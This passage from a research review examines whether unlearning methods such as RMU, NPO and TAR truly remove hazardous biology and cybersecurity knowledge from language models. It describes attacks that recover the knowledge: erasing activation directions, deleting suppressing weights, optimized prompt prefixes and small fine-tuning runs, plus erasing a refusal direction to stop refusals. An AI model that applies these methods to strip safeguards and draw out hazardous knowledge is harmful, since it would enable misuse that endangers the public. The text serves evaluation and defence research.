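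Small choices in the method can change the score considerably. Using the direction along which the activations vary most, instead of the difference between averages, the RMU model scored 53.7% on prompts with chat markers and 34.1% on prompts without them. A tester who tried only the second format would have reported that the model was resistant.

#### How concentrated the suppression is

For RMU, erasing the direction at layer 7 alone gave 56.7%, recovering 78% of the loss, and erasing it at the three layers RMU had altered recovered all of it. With NPO and DPO, no single layer gave more than about 38%, because their suppression is spread through the whole model. This fits how they were trained, since both objectives act on the output and let the optimizer adjust any layer, while RMU's objective targets a specific one.

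*Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, a small independent project, repeated the experiment on a different model, Llama-3-8B. Erasing the direction raised the RMU version's score from 28.0% to 53.9%. The original model scores 73.2%, so this recovered 57% of the score lost to unlearning. Erasing random directions, a control the earlier work lacked, brought no significant recovery, which rules out the possibility that any large enough disturbance of the activations would restore correct answers.

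The project also tested whether unlearning depends on the same direction as refusal. In a variant of RMU, erasing the refusal direction cut the refusal rate from 98% to zero, but accuracy on the biology questions did not improve, and the measurements ruled out a gain of more than 1.4 points. Erasing the direction that separated the unlearned model from the original brought the answers back. So unlearning and refusal can depend on different directions. Refusal itself also involves more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal and finds a different direction for each, and parts of the refusal behaviour survive when one of them is erased.

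Erasing a direction has since become a routine check on new unlearning methods. *Red teaming LLM unlearning* describes using it against LUNAR, a method that changed the weights almost entirely along one direction. Erasing that direction restored every forgotten answer on a test set of harmless facts.

### Deleting a small set of weights

Deleting part of a model might bring knowledge back if training had added a mechanism that blocks it, but could hardly do so if training had destroyed the knowledge. Łucki and colleagues looked for such a mechanism with a technique that some of them had earlier used to find the weights responsible for refusal.

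The technique estimates how much setting each weight to zero would change the model's performance on some text. They ran it on the hazardous texts and on MMLU, then deleted the weights that mattered only for the hazardous texts. In an ordinary model, those weights would store hazardous knowledge, and deleting them would lower the model's score on that knowledge. In the unlearned models the score rose, so a good part of the deleted weights must have been suppressing the knowledge.

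Deleting 0.9% of the weights restored 70% of the biology performance that the RMU model had lost. Deleting 2.0% restored 31% for the NPO model, and deleting 2.4% restored 62% for the DPO model. MMLU scores changed by about two points at most, but they are not an independent check, because the researchers had used MMLU to decide which weights to spare.

This evidence is slightly weaker than the evidence from orthogonalization. The paper describes all its tests except fine-tuning as leaving the weights unchanged, but this one deletes 0.9% of the model's seven billion weights, or about 63 million. Deletion adds no facts in any obvious way, but a selection that large, made using the hazardous texts, could in principle carry some information into the model. A simple ranking of weights by importance is very unlikely to encode the answers to an exam. Even so, there is far less reason to suspect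 orthogonalization of adding information, because it uses only one direction per layer.

On cybersecurity, weight deletion recovered 95% of the score the RMU model had lost, but almost nothing for the other two. The NPO model rose from 32.7% to 33.1% and the DPO model from 33.5% to 33.6%. Nobody supposes that training the DPO model to refuse erased its knowledge of cybersecurity, and other tests did raise its score. So when weight deletion fails, it may have missed the mechanism that suppresses the knowledge, and its failure on the NPO model isn't evidence that the knowledge was removed.

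### Changing only the prompt

Of the four tests, changing the prompt is the closest to what an ordinary user could do, because it doesn't alter the weights or intervene on the activations. The early evidence for RMU had also looked strongest on this test. An automated prompt search that quickly overcame an ordinary model's refusals produced only gibberish from a model trained with RMU.

That search adds characters after the question and adjusts them until the model is likely to begin its reply in a compliant way. This is a sensible goal for a refusal-trained model, since a reply that begins by agreeing will usually go on to answer. But a model trained with RMU writes gibberish even when given the start of a correct answer, so a compliant opening would not lead to an answer.

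The added text also comes too late, because a hazardous word in the question has already triggered the noise. That noise corrupts the small signals the search uses to choose which characters to change.

Łucki and colleagues put the added text in front of the question, where it can influence how the model reads the hazardous words. They also rewarded similarity between the model's internal activations and those of the original model, instead of rewarding particular opening words. They optimized the text on only six exam questions and then used it for all 1,273. Even if those six answers had leaked into the text, they could account for no more than half a percentage point of the gains, which were 24 points for RMU, 16.5 for NPO and 21 for DPO.

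The search requires access to the model's weights, so someone with only a chat window could not run it. They could still paste in text that someone else's search had found, if the service ran the same model.

In a second experiment, it also mattered where the researchers looked. They first altered the spelling of the questions at regular intervals, because they suspected that RMU reacts to particular words, and the score hardly changed. Then they used the model's activations to find where it had recognised something hazardous, and altered only those places. On these questions the RMU model came within 2.2 points of the original model, though part of that may be because the alterations also made the questions harder for the original. The NPO and DPO models, and an RMU version of the much larger Mixtral-8x7B, also answered more questions correctly with these alterations, although the researchers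 had tailored them to Zephyr.

#### What prompts recover without access to the weights

Doshi and Cooper Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, used only prompts that anybody could write. They rephrased and translated the questions, and in some runs preceded them with solved exam questions from unrelated subjects. They tested RMU and the gradient-ascent method LLMU, and reported that simple changes could raise accuracy more than tenfold.

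Doshi and Cooper Stickland scored what the model actually wrote and evidently counted a reply that chose none of the four letters as wrong, so a score can fall below the 25% expected from guessing. For RMU on Zephyr, the best prompt doubled the biology score from 14.6% to 29.3%, but accuracy on the questions the model answered fell from 39.1% to 32.1%. Dividing the overall score by this accuracy shows that the model answered about 37% of the questions before the prompt was changed and about 91% after. The changed prompt got the model to answer more often and made its answers slightly less accurate. A score of 29.3% is only a little above guessing, and it is the best of many attempts.

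The result for LLMU on Llama-3-8B is better evidence of retained knowledge. The score rose from 3.0% to 37.4%, and nearly half of the model's answers were correct. The knowledge was still in the model, and the initial score was low mostly because the model failed to respond.

So the prompt-only tests recovered little from RMU models, and Łucki and colleagues also recovered little when they tried paraphrases and translations by hand. Optimized text did switch off most of RMU's protection, but nobody in these studies found such an input without looking inside a model. This counts in RMU's favour if a company keeps its weights private, but it doesn't help an open-weight model.

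Evaluators have begun to account for changes in prompting. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) still tests only prompts, but it scores RMU, NPO and three other methods by the highest accuracy that any of a varied set of changed prompts achieves, as well as by the plain exam score. A maximum over many attempts is always a little high by chance, but it is much closer than an average to what an attacker cares about.

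### How well NPO holds up

NPO leaked the least knowledge in every test except the logit lens, where RMU leaked less. Łucki and colleagues see "signs of deep unlearning" in this and suggest that gradient ascent may be a promising way to remove knowledge from the weights. The difference between a recovered share of 45% for NPO and 101% for RMU is large.

But NPO had also damaged general ability more than RMU had, and orthogonalization lowered the model's MMLU score by another six and a half points, to 45.6%. The recovered share is measured against the original score. A model this damaged may be unable to reach that score even with all its hazardous knowledge intact, so the share may understate how much of that knowledge survived.

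The cybersecurity version is an extreme case. Erasing the direction at all layers left it with 23.4% on the cybersecurity questions and 25.6% on MMLU, which means the model had stopped working. The calculated recovered share would be negative, but that would not be evidence of successful unlearning. When Łucki and colleagues erased a direction at layer 15 only, the model kept its general ability and scored 35.0% on the cybersecurity questions, up from 32.7%. The gain is 23% of a small loss, and it is small enough for measurement error to matter a good deal.

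By their own strict standard, NPO also fails. Orthogonalization without the original model recovered more than half of the biology score the model had lost. These tests cannot show how much of the remaining knowledge is gone and how much is only harder to reach. Fine-tuning on more general biology questions later restored the model's full score, which suggests the knowledge was only harder to reach.

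The DPO column also needs interpreting, because its model was not a typical refusal-trained model. Ordinary refusal training barely affects a multiple-choice score. Epifantsev and colleagues rewrote the WMDP questions to work without the four options and asked Llama-3.1-8B each one ten times. When they restored the options, the model answered the questions it had mostly refused, and it got them right about as often as the questions it had never refused. Most of the difference came from the instruction to reply with a single letter. On questions that the model usually refused, this instruction lowered the probability of the word that opens a refusal from about 0.5 to about 0.05.

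An ordinary refusal-trained model, then, shows its knowledge on WMDP without any of these tests. The DPO model did not, because its training had penalized the correct options. This makes the comparison with unlearning fairer in one respect, because all three models start from the same low score. But the shares of 56% to 62% apply to a model trained to fail this kind of exam, unlike most released chat models.

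### Right letters and unusable text

All these figures measure accuracy on four-option multiple-choice questions. This is enough to tell whether knowledge is still in the weights, since a model cannot answer 65% of difficult questions correctly without some relevant knowledge. But an attacker needs the model to write out a correct explanation, and the tests did not always restore that ability.

Arditi and Chughtai noticed the gap early. They asked about a documented mutation that makes an influenza virus resistant to a drug. The original model named one, and the RMU model produced a few characters and a long run of blank lines. After they had erased the junk direction, the model replied in fluent English that no such mutation was known. Fluency had returned in that case and the fact had not. (Their version of the test recovered only about 71% of the exam score, so the later version might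 have done better.)

Łucki and colleagues found that exam accuracy and fluency did not always rise together. They placed each of 24 optimized texts they had developed against RMU in front of the exam questions and let the model write freely. They then measured the output's perplexity, which is high when the original model predicts the text poorly, as it does with gibberish. Up to an exam score of about 40%, texts that recovered more accuracy also produced more fluent writing. Above that, the relationship no longer held. In prompts with chat markers, the texts that recovered the most accuracy did not produce the most fluent replies, and the texts that produced the most fluent replies had widely varying exam scores. It was fairly easy to get confident, readable answers from the RMU model, but they were often wrong.

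Researchers commonly judge a jailbreak by whether the reply sounds cooperative, either by searching for key phrases or by asking another model to grade it. This method would count a fluent wrong answer as a success and would miss a model that has regained hazardous knowledge but writes illegibly.

*Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* includes a manual check of models' explanations, using small samples of questions where erasing a direction had changed the answer to the correct one. In the RMU model, the explanation supported the answer in 40% of cases, was irrelevant to it in 23%, and contradicted it or made no sense in 37%. The most extreme case was an NPO version of Llama-3-8B, whose exam score rose from 26.6% to 56.4% while it produced incoherent text in response to any prompt.

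Explanations were also often poor in the comparison group, the questions that the RMU model had answered correctly both before and after the treatment. They supported the answer in only 63% of cases, compared with 40% for the recovered answers, and the share that were contradictory or senseless was 37% in both groups. For the original Llama model that share is about 7%. Most of the bad reasoning therefore came from the damage that unlearning had done, which erasing the direction had not repaired. The treatment added correct letters with no explanation, which made up 23% of the recovered answers and none of the comparison group.

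## Fine-tuning on small or unrelated data

Fine-tuning restored more of the NPO model's biology score than any test that adds no knowledge, but it is weaker evidence that the knowledge had survived, because the training may have taught the model the answers instead of uncovering what it already knew. Either explanation was possible when Li and colleagues undid RMU by fine-tuning on the cybersecurity forget set. Later studies used training data that could hardly have taught the model the answers.

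### Choosing data that cannot teach the answers

Łucki and colleagues looked for data with little mutual information with the hazardous knowledge. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

*I*(X; Y) = *H*(Y) − *H*(Y | X)

*H*(Y) is the uncertainty about Y, measured in bits, and *H*(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows X. If all four options on an exam question are equally likely, the uncertainty about the answer is 2 bits. A text that states the answer removes both bits, a text that rules out two of the options removes one, and an article about medieval music removes none.

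Nobody can calculate this quantity for thousands of texts and exam questions, so the researchers went by subject. They fine-tuned each model on between 5 and 1,000 examples from the forget set, from the retain set or from a collection of Wikipedia articles. The forget set has high mutual information with the exam, because the question writers worked from the same papers. General biology papers in the retain set should have little, and Wikipedia articles less still. Their headline results come from the forget and retain sets. These are accuracies on the biology questions in percent, with the recovered share in brackets:

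| Fine-tuning data | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| 10 retain-set examples | 61.6 (92%) | 52.7 (66%) | 57.0 (80%) |
| 5 forget-set examples | 62.4 (94%) | 47.4 (51%) | 57.3 (81%) |

After fine-tuning on 1,000 retain-set examples, all three models regained the original score of about 64%. Fine-tuning on the ten retain-set examples lowered MMLU scores by less than two points.

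The ten-example result is convincing evidence that fine-tuning recovered knowledge the models already had. The RMU model answered about 400 more questions correctly after training on ten pieces of general biology. If the training had taught it those answers, each piece would have had to supply about 40 of them, on subjects that the retain set was meant to leave out. The same reasoning applies to the NPO model, which gained about 295 correct answers, and the DPO model, which gained about 370. Hazardous examples gave no clear advantage, since five of them worked about as well as ten harmless ones for RMU and DPO and worse for NPO, although the different numbers of examples make this comparison rough.

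The argument is much weaker for 1,000 examples, because each would need to supply less than half an answer. This matters most for the NPO model, which regained two thirds of its lost score with ten examples but needed many more to regain the rest. That last third is the part most open to doubt, because a thousand questions on general biology might teach a model something useful about viruses. Fine-tuning the original model on the same thousand questions would show whether they raise its score above 64%, but Łucki and colleagues report no such control.

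They write that relearning through further training is unavoidable, but that the models recovered at a "disproportionately fast rate". Showing that the rate is disproportionate requires comparing it with how fast a model that never had the knowledge learns the same material.

The other tests had left open whether the NPO and DPO models still held the cybersecurity knowledge they were supposed to have unlearned. Deleting weights had raised their scores by less than half a point, but fine-tuning on five forget-set examples raised both to 40.0%, compared with 42.6% for the original model. This recovered 74% and 71% of their losses, respectively, though the margin of error is wide because the losses were small. Even so, weight deletion had clearly missed knowledge that was still there, unless the five examples taught the models the answers to more than a hundred questions.

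### Could the exam format explain the gains?

Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned the RMU model on ordinary texts, and the NPO and DPO models on multiple-choice questions written from those texts, in the same format as the exam. Part of the NPO and DPO models' gains might therefore come from practice with the format.

However, a model that had lost the facts would still have to guess after learning to reply with a letter, so its score would stay near 25%. The format could explain why the knowledge didn't show earlier, but the model must still have had it to score higher.

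If fine-tuning had mainly restored the models' ability to answer multiple-choice questions, it should also have recovered the six and eight points that the NPO and DPO models had lost on MMLU, which also uses four-option questions. After fine-tuning on the five forget-set examples, MMLU accuracy rose by only 1.2 points for NPO and 1.5 for DPO, while biology accuracy rose by 17.9 and 29.4. In the cybersecurity versions, MMLU accuracy fell slightly while accuracy on the hazardous questions rose.

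This check does not rule out a narrower version of the worry. NPO and DPO training penalized correct answers to multiple-choice questions on dangerous subjects, so both models may have learned to avoid the correct letter on such questions. A few counterexamples in the same format could undo this habit without affecting MMLU scores. That would still be evidence of suppression, but of a kind specific to multiple-choice questions, and it would be little help in judging whether the models can explain a dangerous subject in their own words. The different formats also make these figures unreliable for ranking RMU against NPO and DPO. With chat markers around the questions, five forget-set examples recovered 92% of the loss for DPO and 90% for RMU, which reverses their order.

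### Training on some facts and testing on others

Fine-tuning on a handful of examples is safe because it can't teach the model much, but it may be too little to uncover everything that remains after unlearning. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, found a way to train on far more data without giving away the test answers. They start with a set of independent facts, so that knowing all but one doesn't help someone guess the last. They apply unlearning to the whole set, fine-tune the model on four fifths of it, and test on the remaining fifth.

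Fine-tuning a model on four fifths of the unlearned facts and testing it on the rest can help show whether unlearning removed the facts or taught the model to withhold them. If the facts were removed, the model would relearn the ones it was trained on, but its accuracy on the rest would stay at chance. If the model learned to withhold the whole set, training it to give some of the facts again may also bring back the others. The training facts are well suited to reversing this because they come from the material the method tried to hide, and since the facts are independent, training on some doesn't teach the model the ones in the test.

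Their definition of removal also uses mutual information, but between the answer and the model's weights. Their example is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 (the true year) or 1949. Suppose it had been founded in 1949, and developers had trained and then unlearned a model in that world. If the method removes the fact, the final weights would not differ predictably from those of a model unlearned in our world, and the mutual information would be zero. If the two years are equally likely, there is 1 bit of uncertainty before anyone looks at the weights. If an expert could read the right year from the weights 90% of the time, whichever year it was, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty would remain, so the weights would still hold about 0.53 bits of information about the answer.

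Nobody knows the best way to read a fact from billions of weights, so Deeb and Roger use accuracy on the held-out facts after fine-tuning as a substitute. Like other recovery tests, this one is more reliable for showing that information is present than for showing that it is gone.

#### The facts and the results

Independent facts are hard to find. The unfiltered WMDP was unsuitable because many of its questions rely on the same information, including two near-identical ones about a file in the software of a 2014 Jeep Cherokee. Deeb and Roger therefore kept only 785 of the 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions. They also used the years of twentieth-century events, and MMLU questions split into groups of subjects so that they could train the model on some groups and test it on another. For a fourth dataset, they invented people with random birth years, which they first had to teach the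 model.

The study mainly used Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta. It applied RMU, gradient ascent with a retain loss, and training on wrong answers, and kept only models that had lost no more than 5% of their accuracy on the knowledge they were meant to retain. It unlearned the facts as plain sentences but used multiple-choice questions for retraining and testing, so that the format would not confound the result. Each run trained on 628 questions and tested on 157. Results were averaged over two runs, with a margin of error of up to 5.5 percentage points.

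For everything the model had learned in its original training, the unlearned models regained at least 88% of the original model's accuracy. Unlike the recovered share, this rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on the held-out facts after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. Retraining both models helps account for any general benefit from the training, since it raises both accuracies. But the rate also counts correct guesses. If the original model scores 65%, a model that knows nothing and scores 25% by guessing still has a rate of 25/65, or 38%. If unlearning had lowered the score to 30%, a rate of 88% would mean a final score of about 57% and a recovered share of 78%.

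Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, repeated the test with RMU on a slightly newer Llama model and published the scores at each stage. Those scores give recovered shares of 90% on the filtered cybersecurity questions, 88% on the years and 62% on the filtered biology questions. The biology model had lost almost 20 points on MMLU, so damage to the model may explain part of its lower share.

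Deeb and Roger also found that damaging a model more does not necessarily remove more knowledge. They increased the strength of RMU on the historical years until accuracy on the knowledge the model was meant to keep fell to 25%, yet retraining still restored much of the accuracy on the years. This weakens the suggestion that NPO's resistance to other tests shows deep unlearning, because the NPO model was also badly damaged.

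#### Checking the test itself

Deeb and Roger used the invented birthdays to check the assumption that facts in the training part don't help with those in the test. They took a model that had never learned any of the birthdays and fine-tuned it on four fifths of them. The best accuracy they could get on the rest was 31.2%, a little above guessing. Running this control on the historical years or the WMDP questions would require a model that lacks that knowledge, so for those sets the assumption rests on the filtering and the researchers' judgment.

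They also tested whether retraining recovers knowledge that is certainly present. They taught a model the birthdays while keeping the second half of its layers fixed, then made it unlearn some of the birthdays while keeping the first half fixed, so whatever the first half had learned was still in its weights. They made the task harder by having the model retain other invented birthdays, so it had to learn which people's dates to withhold. Accuracy on the forget set fell to 35%, and retraining on part of that set brought accuracy on the held-out part back up to 83%.

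The one clear failure of retraining also involved birthdays. Retraining recovered less than 35% of the original accuracy in models unlearned with the ordinary versions of gradient ascent and training on wrong answers, but far more in models unlearned with RMU. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts added by fine-tuning are stored less deeply and are easier to remove. If so, benchmarks built on invented facts, such as the 200 fictional authors that Zhang and colleagues used for NPO, overstate how durable unlearning is for knowledge from a model's original training. The evidence comes from a single dataset, and the result depended on a small detail of it. In an earlier version, a few names appeared twice with different birth years, and retraining did recover the information. The result changed when a reviewer's question led the researchers to remove the duplicates.

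A method could also defeat the test by hiding each fact in a different part of the model, so that uncovering one fact would not help uncover another. The test does not work for skills such as programming either, because practice on some problems helps with all the others.

### Recovering written answers

Multiple-choice tests don't show whether fine-tuning restores answers that someone could use. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024), Hu, Fu and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University had models write their answers instead. They first made the models unlearn WMDP's hazardous texts, then fine-tuned them on general paragraphs related to 15 exam questions, leaving out any that contained the answers. Each model answered 70 questions, and GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 10.

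Zephyr-7B had an average rating of 5.92 before unlearning. When unlearning trained only a small set of added weights, the rating fell to 1.67 with gradient ascent, 1.09 with gradient ascent plus a retain loss, and 1 with NPO. The fine-tuning then raised it to 5.2, 5.2 and 5.08 respectively, recovering 83 to 85% of the drop in each case. Hu and colleagues found this kind of unlearning especially easy to reverse. Adjusting all the weights did not prevent recovery either. In one model unlearned that way with gradient ascent, the fine-tuning raised the average rating from 1.27 to 6.2.

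These ratings measure what an attacker would want better than exam scores do, but they measure correctness less well. Many of the unlearned models' answers were gibberish, and fluent text on the right subject will get a better rating than gibberish even if its details are wrong. Łucki and colleagues had found this kind of fluent error in the RMU model when they used optimized text to make it fluent again. GPT-4 may notice some errors, but it is no substitute for a biologist, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement in ratings comes from recovered knowledge.

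With RMU, by contrast, Hu and colleagues easily restored multiple-choice accuracy but could not get the models to complete sentences properly again. Success also depended heavily on knowing which layer RMU had altered. Erasing directions also restored correct answer letters more readily than coherent explanations.

Their best evidence against new learning comes from harmless material. They taught Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, about invented authors, and then made it unlearn ten of them. They fine-tuned the model on data that named one book by each author, and tested it on the others. The unlearned model named the missing titles in up to 40% of cases, while a model that had never learned about the authors named none after the same fine-tuning. Since the fine-tuning data didn't include those titles, the unlearned model must have kept them. With lighter unlearning the success rate exceeded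 70%, and further unlearning made the titles harder to recover.

Longer fine-tuning reduced the success rate because the model began to imitate titles from the fine-tuning data. In one case, it made up a book whose title began like the one in that data. Testing only the longest run would have underestimated how much knowledge the model had retained.

### When fine-tuning recovers little

A failed recovery is hard to interpret, partly because fine-tuning on unrelated data is a weak attack, even though its successes are the most convincing. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) uses the invented authors to compare fine-tuning on retain data, on forget data and on both. Using both recovered the most for every unlearning method. Some models seemed robust when the attacker had only retain data, but returned most of the forgotten content once the attacker added forget data. The models could have relearned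 some of that content, because the forget data contain the facts. But a developer who tests only with unrelated text could easily conclude that a fact is gone when it is just well hidden.

A model damaged by unlearning can also appear to resist fine-tuning. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) lightly fine-tuned 11 versions of Llama-3.1-8B that had been unlearned on WMDP. The RMU version regained 27 percentage points, averaged over biology and cybersecurity, and a variant of RMU regained 30. Versions whose internal processing of general text had also changed greatly regained little, because they had largely stopped functioning. Deeb and Roger's recovery from a heavily damaged model suggests that a more thorough attempt might still succeed on these versions.

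Among those 11 models, the ones whose activations on the hazardous material had changed more tended to regain more accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.65). If a large change meant thorough removal, they should have regained less. Models that had barely changed had little accuracy to regain, which probably explains part of the correlation. Even so, a large change in activations is not evidence that the knowledge is gone.

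### Why so little training is enough

Researchers have proposed several explanations for the speed of recovery, and they differ in how well experiments support them.

#### Links between words

Hu and colleagues point out that most unlearning losses lower the probability of each word given the words before it, without breaking the association between the words. If fine-tuning makes the first of two associated words likely again, the model may also produce the second.

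To test this, they had Llama-2-7B memorize lists of common first names containing the pair "Anthony Mark", then applied unlearning until the model never produced the pair. Next they fine-tuned it on the beginnings of the lists, ending at "Anthony", so that the fine-tuning data never contained the pair. After the longest fine-tuning, the model produced the pair again in every test if it had appeared seven times in the original lists, in 97% of tests if it had appeared five times, in 23% if three times, and in none if once.

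Recovery also depended on the fine-tuning text. English text ending in "Anthony" recovered the pair every time, a list of women's names recovered it in 20% of tests, and gibberish with no information about either name recovered it in 9%. Much of the recovery therefore depended on related text, but even gibberish weakened the suppression slightly. The experiment directly supports the idea of surviving associations, but in an artificial case. Knowledge of biology consists of more than word pairs, and these studies did not include an equivalent test for it.

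#### A sharp region of the loss

Another explanation concerns the shape of the loss around the unlearned model's weights. Xiao and colleagues credit Fan and colleagues with this approach in 2025. Near a minimum, moving a weight by a distance *d* raises the loss by roughly ½*ad*², where *a* measures how sharply the loss curves. For a step of 0.1, the loss rises by 0.005 if *a* is 1, and by 0.5 if *a* is 100. If unlearning leaves a model where the loss curves sharply, any fine-tuning that moves the weights slightly could undo the forgetting, whatever the training text is about, which would explain recovery from unrelated data.

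Fan and colleagues' remedy, sharpness-aware minimization, trains the model to keep its loss low at nearby weights as well as at its current ones. If sharpness were the main cause of fast recovery, this should make unlearning reliably more durable. When Xiao and colleagues added it to several methods, it only sometimes reduced recovery, and then only a little, and it often harmed general ability. This result gives the sharpness explanation only weak support, but doesn't refute it, because the remedy may have flattened the loss over too small a region of weights.

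#### Changes along the dominant directions

Xiao and colleagues propose that unlearning changes the wrong part of a model's activations. They measured how the activations varied across texts in the forget set. A few directions, the dominant components, accounted for most of the variation, while thousands of minor components each accounted for very little. Unlearning mostly changed the activations along the dominant components. Fine-tuning the model again often reversed those changes by more than 90%, but it reversed changes along minor components far less.

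Their theory predicts this difference. For a component *k* whose variance is *σₖ²*, the reversed part of the change after an amount of training *T* is approximately

reversed part = 1 − exp(−*c* *σₖ²* *T*)

where *c* is a constant. Suppose a dominant component has a variance of 1 and a minor one has 0.01. Training long enough to make *cT* equal to 3 reverses 95% of the change along the first and only 3% of the change along the second. The dominant components capture features that many texts share, such as their general subject, so every training example pushes the model back in the same direction. Minor components capture details of individual texts, and the pushes from different examples largely cancel out.

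This fits what RMU does to a model. RMU shifts the activations on all hazardous text in much the same direction, so fine-tuning on a few examples may be enough to cancel the shift. But the derivation assumes that the weights change little and that the fine-tuning text shares its dominant components with the forget set. The second assumption is reasonable when both come from the same exam, as in Deeb and Roger's test. It is less likely to hold for general Wikipedia articles, so the theory explains recovery from related data better than from unrelated data.

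Xiao and colleagues went beyond correlation by changing where unlearning acts. They modified the loss of a strong existing method so that it ignored the dominant components and had to work on the minor ones. For comparison, they made it ignore the same number of middling or random directions instead. After retraining on four fifths of the cybersecurity facts, the model that had ignored the dominant components scored 31.6% on the rest, compared with 36.9% and 37.6% for the comparison models. On biology the scores were 26.4%, 29.3% and 29.7%. (They also report how far each score rose from its level before retraining, which exaggerates the contrast on cybersecurity, because the comparison models began at less than 20%, below what guessing would give.)

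All the differences are in the predicted direction, and this is the only explanation in these studies for which intervening on models that had unlearned hazardous knowledge produced the predicted improvement. But the biology difference is only about three points, and Deeb and Roger's margin of error on a test of the same design was up to 5.5 points. A small change in the procedure also reversed the benefit on biology. When the modified loss no longer treated the average activation as a separate component, accuracy after retraining rose to 35.4%, worse than the 29.7% for the unmodified method.

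The same modification hardly helped RMU by itself on WMDP, lowering accuracy after retraining from 49.8% to 48.7% on biology and from 54.6% to 53.9% on cybersecurity. It helped more on the historical years, where accuracy fell from 64.3% to 54.9%. Either the modified loss failed to keep RMU's changes away from the dominant components, or something else also makes RMU easy to reverse.

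## Independent tests of later unlearning methods

Li and colleagues never claimed that RMU would withstand an attacker who holds the weights, so its failure under the ETH tests might be specific to RMU. Several groups have since designed unlearning methods specifically to withstand fine-tuning, and most report good results. Those results need outside testing because inventors tend to stop attacking their own defence once it holds, and outsiders have more reason to continue.

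### Training against a simulated attacker

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, built the attacker into the training. Their method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), starts from a model that has already gone through ordinary unlearning, in this case a procedure that pushes the activations for hazardous text towards random vectors. It then repeats a cycle. The trainers fine-tune a copy of the model as an attacker would, measure how well the attack worked, and adjust the real model so that the same attack would work less well next time:

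TAR loss = *λ* × mean over simulated attacks of *D*(attack(*θ*)) + retain loss

Here *θ* is the model's weights, attack(*θ*) is the weights after a simulated attack, *D* measures the attacker's success, and *λ* is the coefficient of the resistance term. Calculating the exact gradient would require backpropagating through every step of the attack, which takes too many computing resources for a model with billions of weights. The trainers instead calculate the gradient at the attacked copy and apply it directly to the original.

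The choice of *D* mattered a great deal. When the model was rewarded for making the attacker's training loss as high as possible, it learned to make the loss spike during the attacker's first few steps, but the loss stayed low at later steps, so an attacker only had to keep training. Tamirisa and colleagues therefore rewarded entropy, which is highest when the attacked model spreads its probability evenly over all possible tokens. With four possible tokens, an even spread has an entropy of 2 bits, while putting 97% on one token and 1% on each of the others gives about 0.24 bits. Under this reward, the attacker made little progress at any point in the simulated attack.

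TAR was tested on Llama-3-8B with 26 fine-tuning attacks meant to recover biology knowledge, most of them far longer than the attacks used in its training. The unprotected model scored 70.5% on the WMDP biology questions. The TAR model scored 28.1% before the attacks and 35.2% on average after them, so the attacks recovered 17% of the lost accuracy. In the same test, the RMU model went from 31.2% to 64.9%, a recovery of 86%. For chemistry and cybersecurity, the TAR models scored 27.1% and 28.6% after the attacks.

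Accuracy on the MMLU subjects unrelated to biology fell from 67.3% to 54.7%, compared with a drop of 1.5 points under RMU. A lower *λ* kept accuracy at 62.5% but raised the average score after the attacks to 39.9%. Training also took a lot of computation for a fairly small model. It ran on eight data-centre processors for 750 updates, each with a simulated attack of 64 steps, or 48,000 attack steps in total.

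An average over 26 attacks also makes a defence look stronger than it is, since a real attacker would use whichever attack works best. Tamirisa and colleagues report that TAR held up unevenly against fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights, and against some learning rates not used in its training. They also report that an early version failed against attacks that fine-tune first on harmless text and then on biology, scoring 58.7% afterwards. When they added such attacks to the training, the score fell to 29.7%. They offer this as evidence that developers can fix weaknesses as they find them, which is fair, but the early version's failure also suggests that resistance to the attacks used in training does not carry over reliably to others.

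### Flat regions and minor components

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which Fan and colleagues added to NPO in 2025, can be seen as a much shorter rehearsal. Ordinary unlearning lowers its loss *L* at the model's current weights. SAM lowers the worst value of the loss within a small distance *ρ* of them:

SAM loss = maximum of *L*(*θ* + *δ*) over all changes *δ* no longer than *ρ*

Before each update, SAM moves the weights a short way in the direction that undoes the forgetting fastest, calculates the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. This roughly doubles the compute needed for training, but is still much less than TAR needs. SAM simulates only one small step of an attack, while a real attacker can take hundreds, which may help explain why it did so little in Xiao and colleagues' tests.

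Xiao and colleagues based a defence, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), on their explanation of fast relearning. Its loss ignores the few directions in which activations vary most. The best version combines MCU with two ideas from Sondej and Yang (2025). One is a loss that makes the outputs of certain blocks inside each layer, where researchers think factual knowledge is stored, perpendicular to their original values. The other is a filter that removes the dominant directions from each weight update.

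In Deeb and Roger's test, retraining on some of the forgotten biology facts raised this version's accuracy on the others only from 22.8% to 26.4%. The original Llama-3.1-8B scored 64.0%, so retraining recovered 9% of the lost accuracy, compared with 18% on cybersecurity. MMLU accuracy fell by less than a point in both cases, and no other result in this section combines so little recovery with so little damage.

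Most of the improvement came from the filter, though. On biology, the model unlearned with the first loss alone scored 58.8% after retraining. Adding the filter lowered this to 29.7%, and adding MCU lowered it by only about three more points. The benefit of MCU also depends on how many directions it removes. When it removed two instead of eight, the biology score after retraining was 36.7%, higher than the 29.7% without MCU. The gains carried over to two models from other families, Gemma2-9B and Qwen3-8B.

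These figures come from the inventors themselves and mostly concern one kind of attack. Xiao and colleagues note that other routes, such as jailbreaks, may need further defences, and warn developers not to treat robust unlearning as a complete guarantee. The independent tests described below all came out before MCU, so they cannot confirm or refute its results.

### Eight methods under eleven attacks

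Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, ran the broadest of these tests. They applied eight unlearning methods to the biology knowledge of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and saved eight versions of the model from each method, at different stages of training. They added a TAR model published by Tamirisa and colleagues, then attacked each of the 65 models in 11 ways. Five attacks changed only the prompt. The other six tampered with the model itself, two by disturbing its activations, one by deleting weights, and three by fine-tuning it.

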